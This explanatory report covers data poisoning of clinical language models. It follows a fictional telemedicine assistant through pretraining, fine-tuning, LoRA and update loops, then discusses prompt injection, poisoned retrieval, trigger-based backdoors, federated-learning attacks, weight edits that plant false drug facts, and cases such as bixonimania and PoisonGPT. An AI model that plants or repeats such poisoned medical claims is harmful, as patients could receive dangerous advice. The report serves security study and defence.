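# Data Poisoning in the Fine-Tuning and Updating of Clinical Language Models

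## How clinical language models are trained, updated and used

Data poisoning means placing false or manipulated material in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A clinical language model is one that developers have adapted to medical work or that people use for it, such as answering patients, drafting notes or advising clinicians. These models are trained on far more text than anyone can check line by line, and developers often add more after release. A false statement about a drug can enter that text through an attack or by mistake, and in either case training on it can lead the model to give false advice.

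A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes an answer by picking one token after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which training adjusts. The model has no separate list of facts where an editor could look up a drug and correct its entry, so much of the effort to keep false claims out has to focus on the training text.

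### Who relies on these systems

About a third of adults in the United States take health questions to a chatbot. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes and a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms. In March, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, put the share who turn to AI for health information at 32%. Its May 2026 poll found that 29% of adults do this at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier (KFF, 2026).

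Worldwide usage figures come from the companies. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask health-related questions. The earlier announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, reported over 230 million. Outsiders cannot check either count, and the earlier one includes questions about wellness.

In a late 2025 survey, Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. According to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), which reports the same survey, 46% of recent users had asked about the side effects of medication. KFF found that 44% of adults doubt their ability to tell true from false in a chatbot's health information. Monthly users are more confident, with 69% trusting their own judgement, but KFF did not test whether that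 confidence is justified.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians use at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81%, for "any awareness or use" of AI, also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. Physicians most often use AI to summarize research and standards of care (39%). They also use it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), draft replies to patients' messages (19%) and assist diagnosis (17%), though the diagnosis figure may include software that reads images rather than text. The New York Times reported in *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026) that more than half of American physicians regularly use OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical questions, and that, by the company's count, they brought it 30 million questions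 and consultations in one month.

### From a base model to a third update

Larkfield is a fictional telemedicine company. Its assistant answers patients' messages between appointments and drafts replies for the company's doctors to sign. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) lays out a few ways for a company like this to get a model: license a finished cloud model, buy a commercial service for one task, or fine-tune an open model on its own machines. Larkfield fine-tunes an open model, so it is responsible for much of the training data.

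Pretraining happened before Larkfield was involved. A large developer gathered trillions of tokens of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, mostly from people who had no idea that they were supplying training data. The developer started from random weights and adjusted all of them to reduce the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

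Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $N$ for the number of tokens in the training text, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it in the same document. $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the actual next token, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a web page describes two drugs, the next word is "safe", and the model gives this word a probability of 0.02. The loss on that token is $-\log 0.02$, or about 3.9. The training software calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If training on many similar pages raises the probability to 0.5, the loss on the token falls to about 0.7. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the drugs are safe, so it is the same for a correct drug leaflet and a forged one. Training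 lowers the probability of a false claim only if other text in the corpus contradicts the claim often enough or in similar enough contexts.

Automatic filters do nearly all the checking at this stage. They discard duplicates, spam and pages that score low on a general measure of quality. Staff may read samples, but the corpus is so large that a sample will almost certainly miss any particular false sentence about a drug.

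Larkfield's own training of the model begins with continued pretraining. Its engineers use the same loss as in the original pretraining, but on a narrower body of text: open-access papers, drug labels, treatment guidelines and several years of the company's own notes. The training text now comes from publishers, regulators and Larkfield's doctors. Training starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them to fit the vocabulary and conventions of medical writing.

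The checks on clinical training text are mostly about privacy. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy threats to language models in healthcare, Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) describe the data engineers and machine-learning staff who clean clinical records before training, and the methods that protect patients' identities at this stage, such as masking names or adding statistical noise. They warn that these methods fail against manipulated records that enter the data before the methods are applied. For example, removing names and dates from a note does not correct a wrong dose.

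Supervised fine-tuning makes the model answer questions. Pretraining alone gives a model that continues text, so a patient's question might get an answer or might get three more questions in the style of a web forum. Larkfield collects 10,000 example questions, each with the answer that the assistant should give. Its doctors write some, public datasets supply others, and a larger language model generates the rest. The loss is close to the earlier one:

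$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $q$ is a question, $a$ is its answer, $|a|$ is the number of tokens in that answer, $a_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $a_{<t}$ is the tokens before it in the answer, and $M$ is the number of answer tokens in the whole set. Only the answers count towards the loss, and the questions serve as context. So a false answer in $D$ directly trains how the model answers patients, while a false claim in a journal article has to carry over from the article's style of writing to the model's answers. Larkfield's doctors read this set more closely than any other, but they check only samples of the generated answers.

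In the next stage, preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In one common method, engineers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher on that model, with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier version. In another, direct preference optimisation, they adjust the weights directly from the pairs, without a second model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The raters may be doctors, paid non-experts, users or another language model. The usual check is whether raters agree with each other, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is medically correct, since several people can choose the same wrong answer because it is reassuring.

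Before release, Larkfield tests the assistant on medical exam questions and on cases its doctors wrote, and a clinical lead approves the result. The weights then stay fixed. A patient may insist that two drugs are safe to take together, but her words can affect other people's answers only if Larkfield later trains on them or stores them where the assistant can look them up.

Larkfield does train on them. It keeps patients' messages and ratings, the doctors' corrections to draft replies, and new clinical notes. Privacy staff remove identifying details; engineers drop duplicates and very short exchanges. Every few months the company trains again:

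- The first update adds new drug labels and guidelines through another round of continued pretraining.
- The second turns the replies that doctors signed into new examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of these are the assistant's own drafts, which a busy doctor signed without changing a word.
- The third uses patients' ratings for preference tuning.

This repeated cycle is the update loop. If the engineers start each update from the previous version's weights, the new version keeps what the previous one learned, including falsehoods whose source is no longer in the dataset. If they instead retrain the open model on all the accumulated data, the new version can keep only what is still in the data or in the open model itself. In either case, the main safeguard is to repeat the release tests and compare the scores with the previous version's, but this can catch only the errors that the tests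 cover.

### LoRA adapters

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computing time, so Larkfield runs its later training with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$ (engineers usually also multiply $BA$ by a constant). $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$, the rank, is small. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the original matrix has about 16.8 million weights and the adapter about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Training uses the same loss functions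 as before but updates only $A$ and $B$.

An adapter can still introduce false content, because a small change to many matrices is enough to alter what the model writes. However, using an adapter makes the change easier to locate. Larkfield can store the adapter as a separate file and switch it off, leaving the open model unchanged. It can no longer do this if the engineers permanently add $BA$ to $W$ and keep no copy of the original. Approval of the open model is also weak evidence about the assistant, since each new adapter can change the assistant's answers.

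### Poisoning and the faults that resemble it

Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, slows the body's breakdown of simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Taking the two together can raise the level of simvastatin enough to destroy muscle tissue and damage the kidneys, so drug labels rule out the combination. A Larkfield patient who takes simvastatin might come home with clarithromycin for a chest infection, ask the assistant whether she can take both, and read that they are safe together. This false answer could have any of five causes.

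If the cause is data poisoning, somebody placed the claim in text that Larkfield trained on, intending the assistant to repeat it. Because the claim is now in the model's weights, other patients who ask about the two drugs may get it too, worded differently each time, and starting a new conversation does not remove it. Tahera and colleagues describe a clinical version of this attack as part of a threat model, an analysis of what an attacker could do. In their version, fabricated patient records distort later fine-tuning after entering the data streams that hospital systems exchange.

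Accidental contamination affects the patient in the same way as deliberate poisoning, because the model's weights encode the incorrect claim in both cases. The source might be an outdated leaflet, or a note template with an error that the clinic's software copied into thousands of records. The distinction still matters when choosing defences because an attacker, unlike a faulty template, can learn how a filter works and write text that evades it.

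The assistant can also be wrong when its training data are right, and such errors are common enough to complicate any accusation of poisoning. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which Bischof and colleagues gave real patients' medication lists to GPT-4 and to three established interaction checkers. The standard tools identified 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 identified 80. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may well do better, so the size of this gap can't be assumed to apply to current systems. The comparison still shows that a language model can miss most interactions without any attack. Bischof and colleagues also got different outputs when they repeated identical queries. If the Larkfield patient asks again and gets a correct warning, that is consistent with ordinary error, but it doesn't rule out poisoning, because a planted claim may make a false answer more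 likely without making it certain.

Prompt injection manipulates a model through its input without changing its weights. The patient might paste in a web page about her antibiotic that contains hostile instructions, perhaps in text too small to notice, that lead the assistant to call the combination safe. The false answer is limited to that conversation. Anyone who asks the same question in a new conversation without the page, including her, gets the usual warning.

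Many assistants use retrieval, in which software looks up documents for each question and gives them to the model with the question. In poisoned retrieval, an attacker alters a document in that collection and can reach every patient whose question causes the software to retrieve it. The false answer may include a citation, which makes it more convincing. This attack also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the false answer should stop once Larkfield removes the document.

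A prompt injection can later become data poisoning. If Larkfield saves the conversation that included the hostile web page and then trains on the assistant's reply, the false claim can reach patients who never saw the page.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker's narrowest aim is to make the assistant repeat a single false claim, such as the one about simvastatin and clarithromycin. The assistant stays competent at everything else, but any ordinary question about the two drugs may elicit the false claim. This is called untriggered misinformation. Exam scores detect it poorly, because one new wrong answer on a 1,000-question test changes the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, and most tests will not include the relevant question.

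An attacker might instead want to make the assistant unreliable on a whole subject, such as the dosing of blood thinners. This requires many errors in the training data, but they need not be consistent with one another. A test with enough questions on blood thinners should detect the drop in accuracy, though an average score across all of medicine may hide it.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or other feature. Larkfield's assistant could warn correctly about taking simvastatin with clarithromycin in every test, and call the combination safe only when the message contains the trigger. If the trigger is an odd string of characters, the attacker, or someone who got it from the attacker, has to put it into the message. The attacker has nothing more to do after planting the backdoor if the trigger is a brand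 name that patients type anyway.

Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the proportion of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. If 200 test messages contain the trigger and 150 of them get the false answer, the rate is 75%. To show a backdoor, an experimenter also needs the rate without the trigger. If 70% of messages without the trigger also got the false answer, the model would mostly have learned to give that answer whether or not the trigger was present. Studies differ in what they count as a success, from a wrong letter on a multiple-choice question to a free-text answer that a doctor judges harmful, so a 75% rate in one study may represent much milder errors than a 40% rate in another.

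The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison share is their proportion of a stated body of training data. Fifty false answers among Larkfield's 10,000 fine-tuning examples make a poison share of 0.5%. The share would be close to zero if the same fifty answers were measured against the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but their effect on the assistant would be the same.

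## Where false medical content can enter

To poison Larkfield's assistant, an attacker has to get false text into something the company trains on. The difficulty depends on the route, since anyone can publish a web page but few people outside a hospital can add to its records. The evidence also varies by route. Most poisoning experiments put the poisoned examples directly into the training set, so they show how the examples affect a model but not how an attacker would get them there.

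### Web pages and preprints

An attacker needs no special access to post a web page or a preprint, a study shared online before other scientists have reviewed it. Much of this text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of the web. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes and has been one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI since 2020. Developers mainly rely on automatic filters to check the text, and these do not test whether medical claims are true.

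These corpora already contain a lot of false medical content, even without an attacker. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how many documents in three open pretraining corpora support disputed medical claims. In one of them, Dolma, about 46,000 documents support a link between vaccines and autism, and about 27,000 support using ivermectin for COVID.

The share of documents that support a false claim matters too, since the rest may counteract them in training. Only 31% of Dolma's documents on vaccines and autism support a link between them. The share is 52% for Gerson therapy, a diet-based alternative cancer treatment, and 66% for magnet therapy for arthritis, although only about 330 documents support magnet therapy. A model may therefore learn an obscure false claim more easily than a famous one that thousands of pages debunk. However, a model's answers may not closely match these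 shares.

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that errors do pass from the web into a model's weights. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that researchers at QUT, an Australian university, gave several models passages from two 1950s papers and checked whether the models continued them with the phrase. GPT-3, released in 2020, did, but older models did not. GPT-3 had no web search, so it could not have looked the phrase up. The researchers concluded that the phrase had probably come in through Common Crawl. The phrase isn't medical and it spread by accident, but researchers who pretrained their own models on poisoned web text have shown that deliberate medical falsehoods can enter a model the same way.

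### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made the best-known attempt to get a false medical claim into commercial chatbots. To show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers, she invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and blamed it on screens. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she made up a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to treat both as credible sources. She then mentioned the condition in blog posts and preprints.

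Anyone who read the preprints would have noticed that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the methods section said that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström expected some filter to stop the preprints and was surprised that none did.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Perplexity, a search-based answer service, gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*.

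Some of these answers came from questions that already contained the word "bixonimania". When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The preprints misled people too. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* asked about it.

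Osmanovic Thunström attributes the chatbots' answers mostly to training, with Common Crawl as the source, but also mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet. The dates favour live search, at least for the early answers. Her first posts went up in March 2024, and the first preprint followed on 26 April, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The chatbots were already describing the condition in April. Developers normally need months to collect and filter text, train on it and test the result before release. Copilot and Perplexity are also search products, so they would have looked the word up.

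A direct test would be to ask the same model the same question with its search tool switched off. Osmanovic Thunström describes no such test in the interview. According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, Google replied that the earlier answers came from older models. That reply is consistent with either explanation.

About a month after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania. It replied that it didn't recognise the term and that it might be a typo. ChatGPT was probably answering from its weights, because a web search would probably have found the news coverage. The fake disease had probably left little trace in those weights, because a model that had learned the claim well would have repeated it. However, this was only one conversation. When Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude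 and ChatGPT directly in May 2026, all three said that the disease wasn't real.

The April 2024 answers therefore most likely came from search, and it is still unclear whether any model also learned the claim in training. On this evidence, bixonimania was mainly a case of poisoned retrieval, though people often cite it as data poisoning.

The difference affects how to remove the claim, and removal can be slow even when search is the source. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that gave different invented details to each visiting scraper (a program that copies web pages). They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the details in each answer to identify the scraper that had collected them. Chatbots often repeated details that only search engines' scrapers had received. Once a search engine had indexed a site, taking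 it offline largely failed to stop chatbots from using its content, because the chatbot's developer or the search engine could still hold a copy. The preprint server has since taken down both bixonimania studies, but chatbots could have kept using stored copies for some time afterwards.

### Public datasets and machine-written examples

Larkfield takes some of its 10,000 fine-tuning examples from public medical datasets. To poison this data, an attacker would have to contribute to a dataset, gain control of a maintainer's account, or publish a new dataset that developers adopt. The false content would then have to get past the maintainer's review and any reading Larkfield does itself. Larkfield can also compare checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, to confirm that it received exactly what the maintainer published. This catches tampering in transit but not false answers already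 in the published file.

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that a model learns from poisoned examples once they are in its fine-tuning set. The claim that someone could first get them into a dataset medical developers use is based on reasoning about who has access.

A larger language model writes many of Larkfield's other examples. An attacker could influence these by altering that model or the documents it draws on, and the model's ordinary errors would do the same damage. Larkfield's doctors are the main check, but they read only a sample. Suppose the larger model wrongly states in 12 examples that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together. If the doctors read a random 5% of the generated answers, the chance that they see none of the 12 is about $0.95^{12}$, or 54%. A doctor who does find one can ask the engineers to search for the rest. The case for an attack by this route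 is so far mostly theoretical. It is based on how developers generate data, and the experiments on fine-tuning make it plausible.

### Hospital records and the people who handle them

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the routes for data poisoning inside hospitals in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They ran no new experiments, but reviewed 41 security studies and used them to build eight hypothetical attack scenarios, which cover scans, scheduling and organ allocation as well as language models.

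The typical attacker in this threat model is an insider, such as a radiology technician, a clinical data analyst, a research coordinator or someone who enters documentation into patient records. This person can add false material during normal work and knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses, but has no access to the model's code, the training machines or the software that staff use to run the finished model. The same reasoning applies to contractors whom a developer pays to write or rank example answers. In one scenario, an insider adds 100 to 200 poisoned examples to the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a clinical language model, and the model learns to favour certain drugs when a subtle cue appears.

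Hospitals check their data, but mostly for mislabelled or damaged entries. Abtahi and colleagues argue that a deliberately false entry would pass these checks because it looks like a normal one. But a poison share of 2% to 20%, as in the drug scenario, is large enough for a doctor reading a modest sample to come across some of the false entries. Whether the doctor would recognise them as false depends on how far they stray from normal practice. Record systems also usually log who made each entry, which helps investigators once someone becomes suspicious.

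Outsiders might submit fabricated records, as in Tahera and colleagues' threat model, or send people to pose as patients. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a clinical note, would record these histories as told, and the hospital would later train a model on the notes. The false visits would make up less than 0.1% of the data.

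Detecting such a campaign would require comparing visits across many patients, which hospitals tend to avoid because of privacy law. Abtahi and colleagues regard this as an operational hurdle and note that both American and European rules can permit security monitoring. They estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but this covers only payments of $100 to $400 per person, not writing and coordinating hundreds of consistent histories or the risk that a recruit reveals the plan. They rate their confidence in the scenario as low and say it has no precedent.

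False medical content could plausibly enter the training data through records or insiders. Laboratory experiments support the claim that such content can affect a model, but they mostly used data unrelated to hospitals.

### How the estimates of 100 to 500 samples and 6 to 12 months arose

Abtahi and colleagues' most striking claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, whatever the size of the training set. The figures come from the experiments in their review, which they group by type of system:

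| System | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, fine-tuned on instructions | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
| Language model, trained on feedback | 100–250 | 60–75% | Controlled experiments with synthetic feedback |
| Language model, trained jointly by several sites | 250 | At least 60% | Simulation with one malicious participant |
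| Image classifier (convolutional network) | 100–500 | 70–95% | Standard image collections, some medical images |
| Image classifier (vision transformer) | 200–400 | 65–85% | Standard image collections |
| Scheduling agent | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated environments |

The range of 100 to 500 therefore covers very different systems and tasks. Abtahi and colleagues list the first row under "clinical documentation and diagnosis", which is where a hospital might use such a model, but the experiments used general language datasets. The language models had at most 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The success rates count only inputs that contain a trigger, so they measure backdoors and give little indication of how many examples it would take to make an assistant answer an ordinary question falsely.

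Abtahi and colleagues gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks with measured results. That is a sensible way to find out what attackers can do, but it tends to leave out failed attempts. The range is better read as evidence that a few hundred samples have been enough in several experiments than as an estimate of how many an attacker would need against a particular hospital.

A proposed explanation for why the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data is repetition. Training usually passes over the data several times, so 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes, however many clean samples there are. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that clean data never dilute the effect, especially if they directly contradict the false medical content.

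The estimate of 6 to 12 months to detection has a weaker basis. Abtahi and colleagues say that they derived their time frames through expert judgement, informed by the experiments. None of the experiments in the table timed how long a hospital took to notice a poisoned model. Yet the paper's summary of results places the 6 to 12 months among its "empirical findings", which makes the number easy to misquote. The estimates also vary a lot by scenario:

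- three to six months for a manipulated scheduling system
- 6 to 12 months for the language model that favours certain drugs
- more than a year, or never, for the scripted clinic visits
- three to five years for organ allocation, where harm shows up only in long-term survival.

Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five of the eight scenarios and low for three. They rate none as high, because that rating requires direct support from healthcare-relevant experiments.

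### Hospitals that train a model jointly

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' records. A coordinator sends every hospital the current weights. Each hospital trains on its own records and returns only the changes to the weights, and the coordinator combines them, commonly as a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

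Here $\theta$ is the current set of weights, $K$ is the number of hospitals, $n_k$ is the number of training examples at hospital $k$, $n$ is the total across all hospitals, and $\Delta_k$ is the change that hospital $k$ sends back. The coordinator then sends out $\theta_{\text{new}}$ and the process repeats.

An attacker needs to control either one participating hospital's data or the machine that computes its update. With 50 hospitals of equal size, that hospital's update counts for 2% of the average. But every hospital receives the combined model, so a backdoor that survives the averaging reaches all 50. The attacker can poison the local records and train normally, or alter the update $\Delta_k$ directly, which requires no false records.

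Federated learning's privacy protection weakens the usual checks, because the coordinator can examine the numbers in each update but can't read the notes behind them. The coordinator can discard or shrink unusual updates, but Abtahi and colleagues argue that a careful attacker can keep updates within the normal range. In their example, 250 poisoned samples make up 1.25% of one hospital's 20,000, which its staff might notice, but only 0.025% of the data across 50 such hospitals.

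Researchers have simulated this route in an experiment that Abtahi and colleagues cite. Each participant had 10,000 examples, and one malicious participant among honest ones used 250 poisoned examples. The attack worked at least 60% of the time. Abtahi and colleagues also describe a hypothetical hospital version, in which one of 20 to 50 institutions causes a shared pathology model to misclassify rare cancers.

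### Base models obtained from others

Larkfield downloaded its open model from a public repository. If someone had altered the weights before the download, the assistant could give false advice even though every document in Larkfield's own training data was correct.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, showed how small the alteration can be. They changed a single weight matrix in one layer, about 1.1% of the model's weights, to replace a true medical association with a false one. The edit has the form

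$$W' = W + uv^{\top}$$

where $W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ is the edited one, $u$ is a column of numbers and $v^{\top}$ is a row of numbers. This is the same shape as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, but the attacker calculates it for one chosen fact. Roughly speaking, $v$ responds when the text concerns a particular subject, such as insulin, and $u$ then pushes the model's output towards the false association. In one of their examples, insulin becomes a treatment for low blood sugar, which it would make worse.

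Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical facts. On average, the edited model was less likely to complete a statement correctly and much more likely to complete it with the false fact, even when they reworded the statement. False facts also appeared in longer answers. For example, after the model was edited to present nitroprusside, a blood-pressure drug, as a treatment for high blood sugar, it repeated the claim in several contexts.

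General tests did not reveal the change, and the edited model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, stayed the same. Han and colleagues also tested Llama-3 8B, an open model from 2024, more broadly with 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the American medical licensing exam. The edited model's answers differed from the original model's 36% of the time. Some of those changes may have been harmless, because the original model also makes mistakes.

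Han and colleagues distinguish their method from data poisoning because it needs no poisoned dataset. In their comparison, the direct edit was better than fine-tuning on false statements at producing the false claim, and it disturbed unrelated answers less. They report that the false facts persist over time, but they tested this within one conversation, by asking unrelated questions before returning to the original one. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the facts were almost certain to persist. The test doesn't show whether a planted fact would survive Larkfield's fine-tuning.

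An attacker would still have to get somebody to use the altered model, and one way is to impersonate its developer. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model, to give a false answer about the first moon landing. It then uploaded the model to the repository Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's. Larkfield could catch a copy like this by checking the publisher's name and comparing the file's checksum with the one the real developer published. Neither check would help if the model were altered at the developer.

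Both demonstrations used models that are now old. Abtahi and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a commercial supplier. In their scenario, a government, a competitor or a rogue employee adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while the supplier is pretraining a medical model, which 50 to 200 institutions then adapt for their own use. Hospitals would have little chance to inspect the training data, and each would see only its own share of the errors. The editing experiments demonstrated the threat from an altered base model, but the attack on a supplier is hypothetical.

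### The record of real incidents

Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight scenarios as "not documented incidents", and none rests on a confirmed attack on a clinical model in service. Their main real-world precedent for the supplier attack is SolarWinds, in which attackers compromised a software company's build process and so reached thousands of its customers. That attack shows that organisations can install something harmful from a supplier they trust, but it involved ordinary software and no poisoned training data.

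The lack of a confirmed poisoning case is weak evidence either that nobody has tried or that attacks are going undetected. An assistant can give the same bad advice whether or not it was poisoned, so a hospital may attribute the advice to ordinary error and never look for an attacker.

Of the well-documented cases, bixonimania comes closest to a real incident, because someone deliberately planted false medical content and chatbots passed it on to the public. But that person was a researcher testing the system, the chatbots were general-purpose rather than clinical, and the content probably reached them through search rather than training.

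Companies promoting their products or services can also influence medical answers without a deliberate attack. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all conditions with links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Either search or training could have led the chatbots to this information, and the providers may have written their pages only for human customers.

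## False answers and false reasoning in supervised fine-tuning

Suppose that four of Larkfield's 10,000 fine-tuning examples ask about taking simvastatin with clarithromycin, and that three of the four answers call the combination safe. Few patients will ask about the two drugs in exactly the same words as the examples, so the false answers can harm most patients only if the model learns to repeat the error on similar questions.

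### How a wrong answer reaches similar questions

Suppose that one of the false answers starts with "Yes". Before fine-tuning, the model might give "No" a probability of 0.90 and "Yes" a probability of 0.05, so the loss on this token is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. The model gets its probabilities from a raw score $z_j$ for every possible token $j$, and the loss changes with each score as follows:

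$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the token in the example answer and 0 for all others. The slope is $0.05 - 1 = -0.95$ for "Yes" and $+0.90$ for "No". Training moves each score against its slope, so the score for "Yes" rises and that for "No" falls. The change is largest when the model is confident in the correct answer and shrinks as the model learns the false one.

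The software can only move these scores by changing weights, and the model uses the same weights for every other question. For one small training step on question $q$ with answer $a$, the effect on a different question $q'$ is roughly

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(a \mid q') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta$ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight that training can change. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If both questions depend on the same weights in the same way, the sum is large and the false answer becomes more likely for both. A patient who gives a brand name for clarithromycin and mentions "my statin" will probably be affected. A question about a sprained ankle has much less in common with the example, so its answer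 should hardly change.

Correct examples push in the opposite direction, but mainly when they concern the same subject. Suppose the model can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" to one question, and the dataset has $n_f$ false and $n_c$ correct answers to it. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer, the total loss is $-n_f\log p - n_c\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{n_f}{n_f + n_c}$$

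With three false answers and one correct one, the formula gives 0.75. Fine-tuning usually stops well before that point, and the model starts with what it learned in pretraining, so 0.75 isn't a prediction. But the formula shows why the other 9,996 examples may offer little protection.

### False answers that come with reasons

Fine-tuning examples usually explain their answers, and a false explanation gives the model more to learn from than a false answer alone. The loss counts every token of the response, so a bare "yes" provides one token of false training and a paragraph provides dozens. The explanation may also apply to more drugs than the question covers, as when an answer about clarithromycin and one statin includes a false account of how clarithromycin affects statins in general.

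Explanations also make the error harder to catch. One of Larkfield's doctors can check a one-word answer of "safe" against the drug label in seconds. An explanation may contain five true statements and one false step, and whether that step is false may depend on the patient. For example, advice against a vaccine is usually wrong but occasionally right, so a reviewer who sees a medical reason for it has to check the patient's history.

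In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, an early experiment on clinical text, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) produced false answers of this kind with BioGPT, a small biomedical model based on the design of GPT-2. They poisoned both the original model and a version they had first fine-tuned on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients. GPT-3.5 wrote the poisoned answers, which were fluent but included an unsuitable drug or procedure. When asked what to give a patient with diarrhoea, one poisoned model named mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, instead of the correct answer, loperamide. It also supplied a mechanism to justify its choice.

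Automatic measures of text quality did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned breast cancer model had a lower (better) perplexity than the clean one, 22 against 39. Das and colleagues measured the attack's success by how often the planted term appeared, so their results don't show how often a doctor would have believed the answer.

### Poisoned advice about real patients

Yang, Jin and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025). They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and had GPT-4 shorten them to about 700 tokens each. They used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

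The models had three tasks: to say whether the patient should get a COVID-19 vaccine, to prescribe medication, and to choose diagnostic tests. For each note and task, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer and a manipulated one. In the manipulated answers, it argued against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a pair that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered a long list of scans.

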